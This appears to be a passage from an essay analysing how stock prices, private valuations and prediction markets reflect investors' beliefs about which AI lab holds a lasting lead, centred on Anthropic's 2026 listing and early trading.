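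Shares of Chinese chipmakers rose instead. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose as much as 5.4% the following Monday because investors expected more competition among AI developers to increase spending on chips. In *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, Lango (2026), who writes for a publisher that sells stock recommendations, made a similar argument about chip demand in general, noting that K3 itself soon ran into a chip shortage.

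Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, said K3's release had wiped $314 billion from IG's valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about 17% of the $1.8 trillion combined valuation from their latest funding rounds, though IG may have started from a different total. Both companies were unlisted, so these estimates are weaker evidence than market prices. Less than a month later, some of Anthropic's backers expected its value to double.

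In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Bond yields depend on expectations for the whole economy, so they can show that investors took a release seriously, but not which lab investors expected to gain from it.

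### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

In August 2026, six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected the company to list in October at $2 trillion or more, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). They already owned shares, so they had a reason to talk up the price. By mid-November, expectations had fallen to about $1.3 trillion. Hürriyet Daily News linked the drop to Anthropic's growth, which had slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third.

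Despite the slowdown, Anthropic was still close to meeting investors' forecast for 2026. In August, they expected its annualized revenue to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year, and another quarter of 45% growth would bring it to about $98 billion. Investors had probably become less confident about later years, or the $2 trillion figure was partly salesmanship.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 18, and their price then changed rapidly.

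| Date | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50, closed just over $97 | US share indexes at seven-month lows |
| November 20 | About $86 during the day | |
| November 24 | $82.78 in early trading, the first fall below $83 | Wider sell-off in technology shares |
| November 25 | Low of $73.85, closed below $83 | |
| November 27 | Up about 11% | |
| November 30 | Up 15.86%, first close above $100 | Rumors about cryptography, index inclusion |
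| December 1 | About $110 | Cryptography papers, published the evening before |
| December 2 | Closed at $111.78 | US agencies' statement on cryptography |
| December 3 | Closed at $121.04 | |

The first day's opening and closing prices come from Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) and Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The $86 figure comes from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026). The $73.85 low and the $110 figure come from MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), and the final close comes from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

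Published market values for Anthropic on December 3 differ, probably because they use different share counts. MarketWatch put the company at $1.58 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it near $2.2 trillion at a similar share price, which implies about 18 billion. The $1.5 trillion valuation at listing also implies about 18 billion, a count that includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Comparing MarketWatch's figure with the listing valuation therefore shows almost no gain, even though the shares had risen 46%. On the larger count, Anthropic's value rose from $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion.

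From the low on November 25 to the close on December 3, the shares gained 64%. If Anthropic's value came entirely from its lead, a small change in investors' beliefs about the lead's chance of surviving each year could explain the gain. At a 10% discount rate, the earlier formula values a lead with a 90% chance of surviving each year at 4.5 years of extra profit. Raising the chance to 97% increases the value to about 7.5 years, a gain of roughly 65%. No investor can know the chance to within seven percentage points, so large price swings are to be expected even when little has changed at the company.

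Few of the shares can trade so far, which makes the price swings larger. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares in the offering, including extra shares for the banks that managed it. That is about 6% of the total. Most other holders have agreed not to sell for a time (a lock-up), so even a moderate number of eager buyers can push the price up a long way.

### Too many causes at once

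The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), so the wider market explains little of Anthropic's 15.86% gain. Six earlier days of trading are too few to estimate its β, but even a β of 3 would leave an abnormal return of 11.5%. However, several things had happened to Anthropic at once, which makes it hard to attribute the gain to any one of them.

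| Event | Why it might raise the price | What it would reveal about the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rumors of a breakthrough in cryptography | Anthropic may have an exceptionally capable unreleased model | A lot, if rivals have nothing similar |
| Inclusion in MSCI's global indexes | Index funds have to buy the shares | Nothing |
| Dario Amodei's essay on AI regulation | Investors may worry less about how Anthropic will manage risks | Little |
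| New "buy" ratings from banks and brokers | They may persuade other investors | Little |

*AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, credits all four. Pejic names only the index inclusion and the cryptography news. Amodei's essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until January, which was bad news for anyone counting on a lead. The shares rose anyway, but there was so much good news that day that the rise doesn't show investors consider such delays harmless.

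Dina had reported by November 24 that MSCI would add Anthropic at the close of trading on November 30. Investors could have bought in advance, so in theory the price should already have reflected the addition. But index funds must buy at any price, and the research firm Intropic estimated that they could take up to 30% of the shares offered. With so few shares available, that demand could still have pushed up the price. A rise caused only by index funds should fade once they have finished buying, and this one had not faded by December 3.

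The cryptography news is harder to interpret. Over the weekend, people speculated that Anthropic had broken RSA-2048, a form of encryption that protects much of the internet. The papers Anthropic published on Monday evening instead described a theoretical attack that would require a quantum computer far more powerful than any in existence. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the shares held their gains on Tuesday. If the rumor had caused most of Monday's rise, the less serious result should have reversed it.

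But the rumor was partly right. On December 2, US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The investors who bought on Monday may therefore have been closer to the truth than they seemed on Tuesday.

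The joint statement also weakens the case that Anthropic's shares rose because investors expected a single leader, since the two labs made their discoveries separately. Investors might have bid up OpenAI's shares too if they had traded publicly, but Anthropic was the only one of the two they could easily buy.

On December 3, Anthropic's shares rose another 8%. Some cybersecurity stocks rose more, with Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both up about 17% at midday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). This suggests investors expected companies to spend heavily on replacing old encryption. The news that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 came after trading ended that day, so it could have contributed to the rise in Anthropic's shares only if investors had guessed it in advance.

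Anthropic's share price may move again in December for reasons unrelated to the lead. Up to 303 million shares will become eligible for sale on December 15, when the first lock-up ends. According to *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026), those shares were worth nearly $28 billion at the late-November price, and Nasdaq-100 funds will buy an estimated $4.6 billion of Anthropic stock when the company joins the index on December 21. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the same index in July.

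### OpenAI waits

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but has put it off until 2027. Altman called a listing this year "ill-advised." Waiting lets OpenAI first see how investors treat Anthropic, but it still has to raise money privately. OpenAI has struggled to complete its current round, according to a Financial Times report cited by MarketWatch. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered that to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

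Pejic thinks Anthropic's listing has left only two contenders, Anthropic and Google. He argues that OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap", a down round being a sale of shares at a lower price than the last one. He expects public investors to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, notice OpenAI's smaller sales and much larger losses, and value it well below $1.25 trillion. OpenAI would then raise less money, fall behind on computing power, and become even harder to sell.

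A rough version of that comparison gives OpenAI the same sales multiple as Anthropic, using each company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's value | Sales multiple | OpenAI's value at that multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | 22 | $0.9 trillion |
| $121.04 (December 3) | $2.2 trillion | 32 | $1.3 trillion |

Pejic's trap looks real at the listing price, but at the December 3 price, OpenAI could justify a $1.25 trillion valuation on sales alone, although investors might still give it a lower multiple than Anthropic because of its losses. An argument about which companies will survive for years should not depend so much on two weeks of trading.

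OpenAI's investors evidently don't think it is finished. They value it at $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized revenue, which is a higher multiple than the public paid for Anthropic at listing. But private investors sometimes receive protections that ordinary shareholders don't, such as being repaid first if the company is sold, so the two prices aren't fully comparable.

### Start-ups without products

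Investors have also put large sums into labs that hope to overtake the leaders but have nothing to sell. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded in 2024. Its founders said they would release no product before building a safe superintelligence. In April 2025, investors valued it at about $32 billion. By May 2026, there were twelve such labs with a combined value of nearly $130 billion.

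Investors' high valuations of both the leading AI companies and the newcomers seem inconsistent. If no newcomer can overtake Anthropic and OpenAI, the newcomers should be worth very little. But if one can do so within a few years, it is hard to see why the leaders are worth trillions.

Only one company can dominate, so one way to test the prices is to add up the chances of dominance they imply. As before, suppose Anthropic and OpenAI would each be worth $500 billion without dominance, and that a newcomer would be worth nothing. The table uses the December 3 price for Anthropic.

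| Value of dominance today | Anthropic | OpenAI | All twelve newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 68% | 30% | 4% | 102% |
| $5 trillion | 38% | 17% | 3% | 57% |
| $10 trillion | 18% | 8% | 1% | 27% |

The prices contradict one another only if the prize is worth about $3 trillion or less and the losing labs are worth no more than $500 billion. Investors can consistently pay these prices for all the labs if the prize is larger, or if they expect several labs to share the market, which is the top-tier claim.

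The newcomers' implied chances should be somewhat higher than the table shows, because a lab that has to raise far more money will issue many new shares. If today's owners end up with a third of the company, the lab needs three times the chance of success to justify the same price now. But investors can also make money if a newcomer never reaches the frontier. A larger company may buy it, or pay to hire its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI. Investors' willingness to fund these labs is therefore only weak evidence that they expect the leaders to lose.

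Venture investors can reply to the charge of inconsistency that they don't expect every company they own to win. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups, and each has an independent 2% chance of returning 100 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. The fund has an 82% chance of losing everything, yet on average it doubles its money. Buying some Anthropic shares as well reduces the risk, because they should do well in many of the cases where all the start-ups fail.

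The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify any particular price. If each start-up's chance is really 0.5%, the same fund loses half its money on average, and owning more start-ups doesn't change that average. Different companies may also have different buyers. If one group gives Anthropic a 60% chance of dominating and another gives OpenAI 60%, the two companies can sell at prices that can't both be right, even though each investor's beliefs are consistent. Short sellers would normally push such prices down, but private companies are hard to short.

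### Betting directly on the best model

Prediction markets measure expected changes in the lead more directly than share prices do. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people can buy a contract that pays $1 if a named company has the best AI model on a certain date. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Unlike a share price, the contract's price doesn't depend on profit margins, interest rates or the size of the AI market.

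Contracts for different dates can show how long traders expect a lead to last. Suppose two labs are equally strong in the long run, and contract prices imply that the current leader has an 80% chance of being first in one month and a 68% chance in two. Its advantage over an even chance falls from 30 percentage points to 18, a 40% drop in one month. If the advantage keeps shrinking at that rate, the leader's chance of being first in a year is 50.1%, so knowing who leads today would barely help predict who will lead then.

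Prediction markets on which company has the best AI model depend heavily on how "best" is defined. They usually rely on Arena's ratings, which reflect users' votes. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, Polymarket traders quickly made Google the favorite to have the best model at the end of the month, yet OpenAI held first place on Epoch AI's index all month. Both rankings could be accurate, since they measure different things, but a business that buys models for difficult work would probably care more about the index.

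Some of these markets are also small enough for a few traders to move the price, and a lab's employees may know about a coming release before anyone else. Most contracts end within months, while shareholders need to know what will happen over years. A contract also pays the same whether the winner is ahead by one point or by ten.

Contracts and shares would be more useful together. Suppose a new model raises Anthropic's chance of being first at the end of the year by 40 percentage points, and its shares have an abnormal return of 2% that day. At a valuation of $2.2 trillion, that is a gain of $44 billion, so investors are acting as if being first at the end of the year were worth about $110 billion. If the shares hardly moved after several such changes, the share price would have to depend on something other than being first.
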